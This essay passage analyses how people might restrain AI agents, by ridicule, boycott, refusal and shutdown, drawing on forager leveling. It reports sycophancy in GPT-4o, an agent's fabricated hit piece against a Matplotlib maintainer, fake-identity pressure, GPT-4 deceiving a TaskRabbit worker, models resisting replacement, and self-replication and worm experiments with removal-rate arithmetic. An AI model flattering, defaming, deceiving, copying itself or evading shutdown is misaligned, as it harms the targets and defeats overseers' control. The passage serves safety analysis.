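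Ridicule can still work if the agent depends on somebody who cares about being laughed at. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and praise plainly bad ideas. Users posted screenshots and made fun of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed that the model's personality had become annoying, and on April 28 the company began withdrawing the update.

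The complaints about GPT-4o affected OpenAI, which had customers to lose and an earlier version ready to restore. They did not embarrass the model, but within three days the people complaining got the same result as if they had.

OpenAI's explanation of the mistake also shows why the third step of gossip matters. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who tried it before the release had seemed to like it, although some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. People judging one answer at a time had apparently rewarded flattery. Once users could compare screenshots, they saw that the model was praising everyone, and they condemned it together.

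Mocking a developer won't get it to change or withdraw an agent if it earns more from the agent than it loses from the mockery, or if it can no longer change what the agent does. When the weights are public, there may be no single developer able to withdraw the agent. GPT-4o was also an easy case, because it did nothing to stop OpenAI from replacing it.

### An AI agent attacks a maintainer's reputation

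Upstarts have always been able to use gossip, just as their critics have. In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a free and widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected it because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent then published a blog post attacking him.

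AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's first account of the incident. The agent had looked through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information. In its post, the agent accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as facts. Shambaugh had authority over Matplotlib and the agent had none, so the agent was using the method that people in Molho and colleagues' study tended to use against someone more powerful.

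In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a follow-up on his site, The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. These comments appeared mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's post, and less often where people had read his account or the whole discussion. His count was informal and he was not a neutral observer, but the first version people hear plausibly has an advantage.

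Shambaugh was unusually well prepared for the attack. He already knew how such agents worked, had removed much of his personal information from the internet, and had time to draft a reply the same day. He thought the attack was ineffective against him but would work on some other people.

The news site Ars Technica then covered the story. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site had to withdraw its article, which attributed AI-fabricated quotes to Shambaugh. The site admitted the error, its reporter apologized, and more than 1,300 comments appeared under its statement. Shambaugh saw this as reputation working properly, because Ars Technica needed its readers' trust and knew it had damaged it. He argued that nothing comparable restrains an agent that nobody can trace and anyone can edit or copy.

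### How far a human directed it

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, called the project a "social experiment." In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator claimed to have told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator said they sent it little else besides messages of five to ten words. A typical reply was "you respond, dont ask me." The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.

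Nobody has verified this account. The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a programming god. Its instructions were to have strong opinions and not back down, but also not to be unpleasant or leak private information. The agent could edit the file, so it isn't clear who wrote which lines.

Records of the agent's public activity support the operator's account to some extent. They show the agent working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. A person couldn't easily have typed all of that by hand, but could have sent a single instruction at any point. On The Shamblog, the victim estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. 404 Media was more skeptical of such stories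 in general, noting that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a great deal of human activity presented as AI behavior.

Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference to people in his position whether the operator ordered the post, since they face the same attack either way. It matters more to anyone trying to stop such attacks. If the operator did order it, the upstart was a person with a powerful tool, and ordinary gossip might have restrained that person if anyone had known who it was.

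After the criticism began, the agent published an apology. It kept submitting code to other projects but doesn't seem to have attacked anyone else. The criticism may have changed its behavior, but the operator had also meanwhile told it to "act more professional." Shambaugh later asked the operator to shut it down, and its account on the code-sharing site GitHub became inactive. As far as anyone can tell, public disapproval worked through the operator, even though he or she was anonymous. There was no obvious AI company to pressure, because the operator had switched between models from several providers and none of them could see everything the agent was doing.

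Words can also influence AI agents without shaming them, because agents read what people write. Shambaugh wrote his reply in the Matplotlib discussion mainly for future agents that might read it, to explain how contributors are expected to behave. But agents can also find the attack on him, and he worried that an AI system screening job applicants might read it and conclude that he was a prejudiced hypocrite.

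### Inventing a crowd

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw an agent use a related tactic during runs in July 2026. The agent used fake identities it had created to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

Among the Ju/'hoansi, it generally took several critics to restrain a big shot, but an AI agent with invented identities can pose as all of them. A target who would ignore one angry stranger may begin to doubt his own judgment when five appear to agree.

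One experiment suggests that strangers can have this kind of influence. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) asked 314 adults in Quebec how they would react to offenses such as someone swearing at a daycare. At first they chose to do nothing 73% of the time. They then saw how 22 other people had reacted, each identified only by a number. The researchers had selected these answers so that 15 of the 22 favored the same response, which was either gossip, avoidance or a rude remark. Afterwards, participants chose that response more often, including for offenses they hadn't seen anyone else judge.

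The offenses were imaginary and 93% of the participants were women, so the result may not hold everywhere. Still, just 22 anonymous answers were enough to change what people thought they would do. An AI agent could produce thousands of such answers to turn people against its opponents or to make it seem normal to do nothing about the agent.

Nobody in a forager camp could invent a fake neighbor, but a coalition that organizes online would have to check that its members were real people. Checking would slow recruitment and create a list of names that the agent might obtain. Shambaugh had one advantage over such a coalition, because the agent couldn't add its code to Matplotlib without a maintainer's approval. He didn't have to convince the agent's supporters or even find out whether they were human.

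## Refusing to deal with an AI agent

Shambaugh kept the agent's code out of Matplotlib by refusing to accept it. Foragers who deserted an upstart also refused to deal with him, and they left him with nobody to rule. Desertion takes less agreement than execution because each family can leave when it wants to, without knowing what the others will do.

Desertion works only if the people who leave can live without the upstart and he needs them to keep his power. According to ethnographers quoted by Thomson and colleagues, Hadza foragers avoided depending economically on outsiders, and Mbuti foragers preferred other forms of exchange to trade because trade created dependence. But among the Okiek, lineages controlled access to honey, the most important forest resource, so a person who left presumably risked losing it.

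### What each side loses by parting

A simple bargaining model shows how the two conditions combine. Suppose people and an AI agent produce goods worth 100 (an invented number, like the others here) when they work together. People could produce 40 without the agent, but the agent could produce nothing without people because it needs them to run its hardware.

If the two sides split the 100 equally, people would lose 10 by walking out and the agent would lose 50, so people can credibly demand more. If they settle where both would lose the same amount by walking out, people get 70 and the agent gets 30, and each side would lose 30. John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem gives the same split. The table shows what happens as the agent learns to do without its helpers.

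| Situation | People alone | Agent alone | People get | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent needs human helpers | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| It can replace most of them | 40 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| It can replace most of them, and people have come to depend on it | 10 | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| It can replace all of them, and people depend on it | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |

Once the agent can replace most of its helpers, people's share falls from 70 to 45, even though they can do without the agent as well as before. If they also let their own skills and workplaces decay, their share falls to 30. When the agent can produce 90 alone, it loses nothing if they leave.

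The model treats people as a single party that leaves together. One helper who leaves alone has far less power, since the agent can usually hire another. The model also assumes that each side respects the other's refusal. If the agent could seize what people produced on their own, their 40 would shrink as well, much as Wrangham's strong male could take what his neighbors refused to give him.

### How dependent people are already

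OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users. In July 2026, 22% of US firms used AI (Tran, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*). The Federal Reserve (2026) put the share at about 18% at the end of 2025, using the same Census Bureau survey.

Counting firms understates how many people AI reaches, because larger firms are more likely to use it. TechInformed, citing the Federal Reserve's note, reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, and that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures come from surveys with different respondents and questions, which explains part of the gap.

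Businesses can use AI without depending on it. Garcia Luna (2026) reports in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* that AI mainly supplements what employees do, and that most firms without it say it doesn't apply to their operations. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its own training program. Of these, 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Most of these businesses could probably stop using AI tomorrow and stay open.

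They would rather not, though. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* reports that in a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, 78% of small firms using AI said that limiting their access would slow growth and 75% said it would hurt their bottom line. Some individuals are attached to AI for other reasons, like the users who defended GPT-4o.

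### The boycott of ChatGPT

In January 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT began urging people to stop using OpenAI's products. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War after Anthropic had refused one.

Farrant (2026) reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* on March 2 that the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million people had taken action. The claim soon rose to 2.5 million and later to four million. These totals counted other actions besides leaving ChatGPT. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the 2.5 million included anyone who had canceled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT, or shared news of the boycott on social media. A reader commenting on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT* noticed that the campaign's website offered several boxes to tick, only one of them for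 canceling, and that the counter seemed to include everyone who ticked any box. According to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, the campaign attributed its four million to website signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data." Adding these together could easily count the same person twice.

Independent estimates show a sharp reaction but little change in use. Kara Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, used data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295% higher on Saturday, February 28, than on the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. Yet the app had only 2% fewer daily US users than a week earlier, and worldwide daily use rose by 3% on Monday, March 2. US visits to the website fell by 17%, but that figure seems to compare a Sunday with the previous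 Monday.

The boycott probably did little financial damage either. Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, put OpenAI's paying subscribers at roughly 50 million and its revenue target for the year at about $30 billion. If all 2.5 million people had canceled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or 2% of that target. The real loss must have been much smaller, since some of those people had only shared a post. OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users at the time and has gained roughly 300 million since.

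### Leaving one product or leaving AI

Many of the people who quit ChatGPT apparently switched straight to another AI system. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, passed ChatGPT in Apple's rankings during the boycott.

Switching is fairly easy because many people already use more than one assistant. Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed 1,999 US users in June. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different main assistants for different tasks. Zou works for Profound, a company with a commercial interest in this market, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a smaller survey, similarly found that 170 active users had used an average of 2.83 platforms each. The main obstacle is the history that builds up with one provider, such as old conversations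 and saved preferences, but Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing it.

Competition lets people punish one developer, much as the Hadza could leave an overbearing campmate and join another camp, but it does far less to level AI agents in general. Moving wouldn't help if every camp had the same kind of upstart, and each newcomer would strengthen the upstart in the camp they joined. People who switch products may even end up using the same model, because several products can run on one model.

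Giving up AI altogether is harder, particularly for a business whose competitors keep using it. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports a survey in which small businesses that often used AI estimated that it saved them the equivalent of 16% of revenue on outside help. They also estimated that they lost 7% of revenue because customers used AI instead of their services. A business that gave up AI on its own would lose the savings, and it would win those customers back only if they gave up AI too.

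These are owners' own estimates, and they may overstate AI's benefits. Some businesses also gain from avoiding AI, with 23% saying they had attracted customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, though that market will support only a limited number of firms.

States face similar pressure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that countries relying on humans for defense, economic development or regulation could fall behind countries that give more power to AI. A Hadza family, by contrast, could leave a camp without falling behind the families that stayed. A law binding every competitor in a country could remove the disadvantage of refusing to deal with AI there, but it wouldn't bind competitors abroad.

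### What AI agents still need from people

AI agents still depend on people for almost everything physical. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. People also build and run the power stations and repair the data centers.

AI hardware needs constant repair. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, and it traced most of them to hardware problems. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the rest. But software can only work around a broken chip, and somebody still has to replace it.

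Money is easier for an agent to get. Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency account can control it, and an AI agent can store a key as well as a person can. The agent still has to find people who will accept the money in exchange for chips or electricity.

An agent also has no legal standing of its own, so it needs a person or a company to own a data center or sign a contract. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US law might allow software to control a company with no human members. Even if courts accepted this, the company would need human suppliers.

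Nobody has shown an AI system running a chip factory, a power station or a large data center without people. Robots are the most likely substitute for those people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But a robot that can't do a repair can't replace a technician, however little it costs to operate, and Forethought acknowledges that robots would need significant technological progress to match humans at all tasks.

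An AI agent that needs human labor may not need willing helpers, because it can deceive people about whom they are working for. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Researchers carried out some of the steps for the model. A technician who would never knowingly work for a rogue AI agent might still repair a server for one that posed as an ordinary customer.

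Refusal is most powerful when it comes from people who are hard to replace. In 2023, about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. They were far fewer than the millions QuitGPT claimed, but the studios couldn't make their shows without them. Chip engineers and power workers might have similar leverage over an AI agent, even without cutting off its hardware.

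### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they have depended on people to function. People sometimes steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but much of their influence comes from being needed.

In the United States, pay for labor equals about 60% of national output, and consumer spending equals about 70%. Businesses therefore need people to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

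If AI systems took over this work, firms and governments would have less reason to look after people. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and each one did what its user asked. Strikes would lose force because employers could replace the strikers, and boycotts because consumers would have less money to withhold.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which rely on revenue from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. They also warn that fixing one problem could make another worse. If a government taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

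Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. He reads Kulveit and colleagues as including only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas job losses and fear could also lead people to organize against AI. He points out that many workers now at risk are highly skilled and may organize better than earlier victims of automation. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

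People would probably resist, but they might not succeed. Jedlička's examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but he accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He also thinks that people who live off AI could form a powerful bloc to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments stop unrest before it has much effect.

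The comparison with oil states may be the weaker part of the argument. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil wealth to make governments more authoritarian, although other political scientists, such as Michael Ross, disagree. Governments also keep paying pensions to people who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote. Evidently, institutions can keep serving people whose labor they don't need. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and ministries, and no state has ever done without people altogether.

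Employers also still need people. In the New York Fed's region, more than 60% of service firms used AI in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier, according to a passage reproduced in Human Progress' *Regional businesses are adopting AI without widespread layoffs*. Yet the New York Fed (2026) found that only 4% of service firms had laid off workers because of AI. This is good evidence that most workers haven't lost their leverage yet, but it doesn't show how long they will keep it.

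### Coups without many followers

Even dictators need people to fight, govern and work for them, and these people may desert. Forethought argues that much more capable AI could end this dependence. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that an army later adopted. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or take control of military robots.

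Such a coup might not require a very large force. Past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Afterwards, the new ruler could replace even the human allies who had helped him. Forethought focuses mainly on people who use AI to seize power, but an AI agent that wanted to rule could gain the same advantage. Its guards would stay loyal however it behaved, which a forager upstart could not count on from his allies.

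Forethought concedes that all this requires AI far more capable than anything available in 2025, and that some routes require governments or armies to put such systems in key positions. Governments and armies could refuse, or they could buy military AI from several independent suppliers and make sure no single person controlled enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought believes safeguards like these could make the risk very low. AI systems trained to follow the law might be more willing than frightened soldiers to disobey an illegal order. But Forethought recognizes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards before attempting a coup.

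A robot army would also need electricity, ammunition and spare parts. Until machines could supply these, a ruler without followers would still be vulnerable to a general strike. But the strikers would have to outlast his supplies, and he could use the robots to force them back to work.

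## Shutting an AI agent down when it can copy itself

People who couldn't stop an AI agent by withholding their labor might try to shut it down. The nearest equivalent among foragers was execution, which permanently removed a tyrant. But an AI agent that can copy itself may still be running elsewhere after one copy is shut down. Most methods of shutting down an agent also leave it possible to bring it back.

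### What could count as an execution

The mildest step is to stop a single copy, and the most drastic is to remove the agent from every computer in the world.

| Action | Who can do it | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping one copy | Its user, or whoever runs the hardware | Yes, by starting another copy from the same weights |
| Withdrawing a product | The company that offers it | Yes, often within days |
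| Halting training | The developer, or whoever controls the chips | Yes, from the last saved version |
| Deleting the weights | Everyone who has them | Only by training a similar model |
| Removing every copy and all the weights worldwide | Nobody acting alone | Only by training a similar model |

Stopping one copy destroys very little, because whatever it has learned on the job is in the text it has processed and the files it has saved. A new copy given the same material can carry on from nearly the same point.

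A company that withdraws a model can restore it just as easily, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in August 2025. It can also keep using the model internally after the public loses access.

Halting training keeps a model from becoming more capable, but it doesn't affect versions that already exist. Developers save the weights regularly during training so that if a chip breaks, they can resume from the last saved version instead of losing weeks of work.

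Deleting an AI agent's weights is the closest equivalent to killing it, provided nobody else has a copy. Even then, the developer usually has the data, software and staff to train a similar model, though this can take months and a great deal of money.

Leveling can be less drastic if an agent runs only on its developer's machines. The developer can end the agent's power over people by stopping every copy and locking the weights away, but somebody then has to guard the weights for as long as they exist.

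Governments can order some of these steps. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a company that refuses. However, a company can't recall copies of the model from computers it doesn't control.

### The training pauses of 2026

Developers halted training several times in 2026. In August, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also shifting resources toward safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

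According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic also paused some training, halting work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorized actions by its model Claude Mythos 5.

OpenAI stopped training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked.

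On October 22, METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this. OpenAI had decided for itself when to resume training, and three weeks later outsiders still couldn't confirm the repairs.

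OpenAI's written rules leave it similar discretion. "Critical" is the highest level in the company's ratings of how dangerous its models are at hacking. At this level, the rules call for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI first gave a model this rating on September 1. By late October it was selling a second model rated Critical, GPT-6.1 Terra, to ordinary subscribers, with the safeguards it had built for the first.

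In the latest delay, Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic planned to use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights from theft.

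Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with an exception for safety work. It also reports that he wanted regulators to be able to block training, releases or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. He described Anthropic's measures as experiments, so the company could drop them.

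Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. But he calls halting AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*), partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

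On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These limits would restrict the capability gap, making people more likely to keep the ability to shut a model down. Lotz says the limits would change over time, so much would depend on who changed them.

The pauses show that a developer can halt training quickly while it controls the machines. They are weaker evidence that people could stop an agent they no longer control. Each pause affected future models, and the companies kept selling the models they had already released. OpenAI's pauses also lasted only weeks, and the company expected to resume.

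### Models that nobody deletes

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within the limits of its assignments and how it reported its work to users. The company reportedly kept the base model for further training.

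Seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. It isn't clear whether Astra uses the same base model as GPT-6.1. If it does, OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 was more like a band correcting a hothead and letting him back into camp than like a band executing a tyrant.

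Anthropic went further in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of every model it used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It reasoned that some users value particular models, that researchers can learn from old ones, and that models might have interests that matter morally. Some Claude models had also behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hoped that preservation would make this less likely.

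Stored weights can do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable hardware, and a coalition's investigators could use them to test what the agent would have done in other situations or to identify copies elsewhere. But anyone who can get at the weights can reverse the shutdown, including a future manager, a thief or another AI agent with access to the company's systems. If the agent had been dangerous enough, people might reasonably prefer to delete the weights, even though they would lose evidence.

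A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public. In February 2023, Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone leaked the weights online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people already had copies. Many companies now publish weights deliberately, including Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. This lets people run a model without depending on its developer, but if the developer later wants to withdraw the model, it can only remove its own download page and stop making improved versions.

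### Whether agents can copy themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private, so an agent running on one of those models would have to steal its own weights before it could spread. It would also need computers to run on and a way to install itself on them.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models in simplified, controlled settings on separate tasks involved in copying themselves. It said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the best models' success rate had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but cautioned that success in these tests doesn't mean a model could copy itself under real conditions.

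More recent experiments have tested the steps together. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told AI agents to break into a computer that had a known type of security flaw. Each agent had to find the flaw, obtain a password, take over the machine, copy a model's weights and software onto it, and start the new copy. A run counted as a success only if the new copy could answer requests.

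Air and colleagues left out the runs in which the model refused to take part. The last column of this table shows the success rate if those runs count as failures.

| Model running the agent | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
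| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The two Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. Refusals made a large difference for some models, but people can retrain a model with public weights to refuse less.

In a further test, Air and colleagues rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine and left it alone. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the third, and so on. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was working when the researchers ended the test.

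The results are impressive, but the conditions were easy. The researchers told the agents what to do, so the tests don't show that an agent would try to copy itself unprompted. Each target had one simple flaw and no further defenses, and every machine had suitable chips. In a separate series of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate dropped from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

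A low success rate doesn't necessarily stop agents from spreading. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers released an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, into an isolated network. Individual attacks often failed, but the worm continued to spread because other copies kept trying difficult targets. A copy that fails to break into a computer may lose only a little time, whereas chimpanzees who failed to kill a rival risked injury at every attempt.

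Air and colleagues also point out that the main companies no longer treat this ability as a reason to restrict a model. Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger one of its stricter levels of protection, and OpenAI moved it into a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

### How fast people would have to remove the copies

Suppose that copies multiply at a rate r while people remove them at a rate d. Starting from one copy, the average number after time t is then

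N(t) = e^((r−d)t)

These invented numbers show how the formula works. If the number of copies doubles every 6 hours and nobody removes any, one copy becomes 4,096 in three days, after 12 doublings. If people start removing copies at once, fast enough to halve the number every 12 hours if no new ones were made, they cancel six of those doublings, and 64 copies remain.

Cutting the number of copies from 4,096 to 64 removes 98% of them, but the remaining copies would still double every 12 hours and be back at 4,096 in three days. To stop the growth, people would have to halve the number of copies every 12 hours, and to shrink it they would have to halve it more often.

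A late start is also very damaging. Suppose the copies double every 6 hours and people notice nothing for three days, by which time one copy has become 4,096. People then start removing copies fast enough to halve the number every 3 hours if no new ones were made. Because the copying continues, the number halves only every 6 hours, and it takes three more days to get down to an average of one copy.

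The formula gives only an average, and chance matters a great deal when there are few copies. If copying and removal happen at random at the rates in the first example, there is a 50% chance that a single copy and all its descendants are eventually removed, because removal is half as fast as copying. If there are ten copies when people start removing them, the chance that all ten and their descendants are eventually removed is about 1 in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰).

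Removing every copy in one sweep is harder than removing most of them. If people searched for 1,000 copies and had a 99% chance of removing each one, independently of the others, they would remove all of them only about 4 times in 100,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). On average, ten copies would survive. If those ten doubled every 6 hours, there would be 1,000 again in about 40 hours.

A second sweep helps a lot if it comes before any survivor has copied itself. In that case, if each survivor again has a 99% chance of removal, the chance that two sweeps clear everything is about 90%. But the misses may not be independent. A copy that escaped because nobody knew about its computer would probably escape the second sweep for the same reason.

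The same dependence can also help investigators. Copies often use the same software and contact the same addresses, so investigators who learn to recognize one may be able to find hundreds, whereas foragers had to overcome one upstart at a time. The agent could respond by making its copies less alike.

### What limits the copies

No agent could keep doubling forever, because each copy needs chips to run on. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the larger Qwen model ran on two advanced chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At two chips per copy, 4,096 copies would need 8,192 chips. Renting them at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour would cost the agent about $393,000 a day.

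An agent could steal computing power instead, but it would still have to find suitable machines. The first few poorly defended ones might be easy to find. After that, the copies would have to compete for machines that were better defended or already busy, and their growth would slow. The formula for N(t) leaves out this slowdown, so it describes early spread better than later spread. More capable models also tend to need more hardware, so the agents people would most want to stop may have fewer machines to hide on.

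Copying can also attract attention. The larger Qwen model has 122 billion weights. At one byte each, sending them to another machine means transferring 122 gigabytes, which good network monitoring should detect. In a minority of successful runs in Air and colleagues' experiments, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, where they were public, instead of sending them from its own machine, though nobody had suggested this. The owner of the expensive chips running a copy might also notice that someone else was using them, or that the electricity bill had jumped.

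An agent could spread more slowly to avoid detection, which would give people more time. The most dangerous period might therefore come before anyone knew the agent was loose, when it could copy itself without hurrying. A developer's own monitoring matters most at that stage, so the weakness that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI is more worrying than its technical description suggests.

### Options of last resort

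If copies had already spread worldwide, governments might consider much more destructive measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three of them for RAND, an American research organization that advises governments. He chose options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect. He assumed an AI that threatened people on a large scale and could survive without human maintainers.

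The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. The pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

Even then, a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data center buildings may offer good protection. The power grid might be damaged more than the computers. The agent would lose electricity, but so would hospitals and the people trying to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

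The second option is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three methods:

- **Routing.** The largest network companies could stop telling other networks how to reach them. Nearly all of them would have to act together, and most are probably outside the United States.
- **Names.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its central servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. If those servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI agent could use the numerical addresses directly.
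- **Physical connections.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Businesses, emergency services and power companies rely on the internet, so shutting it down for long could do immense harm. It would also contain the agent without stopping it, because the existing copies would still be running. People would have to find those copies without using the internet.

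The third option is to use other software against the agent. Programs that Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would spread across computers and use up the processing power the agent needed, while "hunter/killer" programs would find and delete its copies. He considers this approach more likely to work than the other two, though highly speculative. The programs might lose to the agent if their behavior were tightly limited, but without those limits they might become rogue AIs themselves.

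Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to reliably defeat an AI that has already spread around the world. He recommends that governments plan together before a crisis and put the most effort into preventing one.

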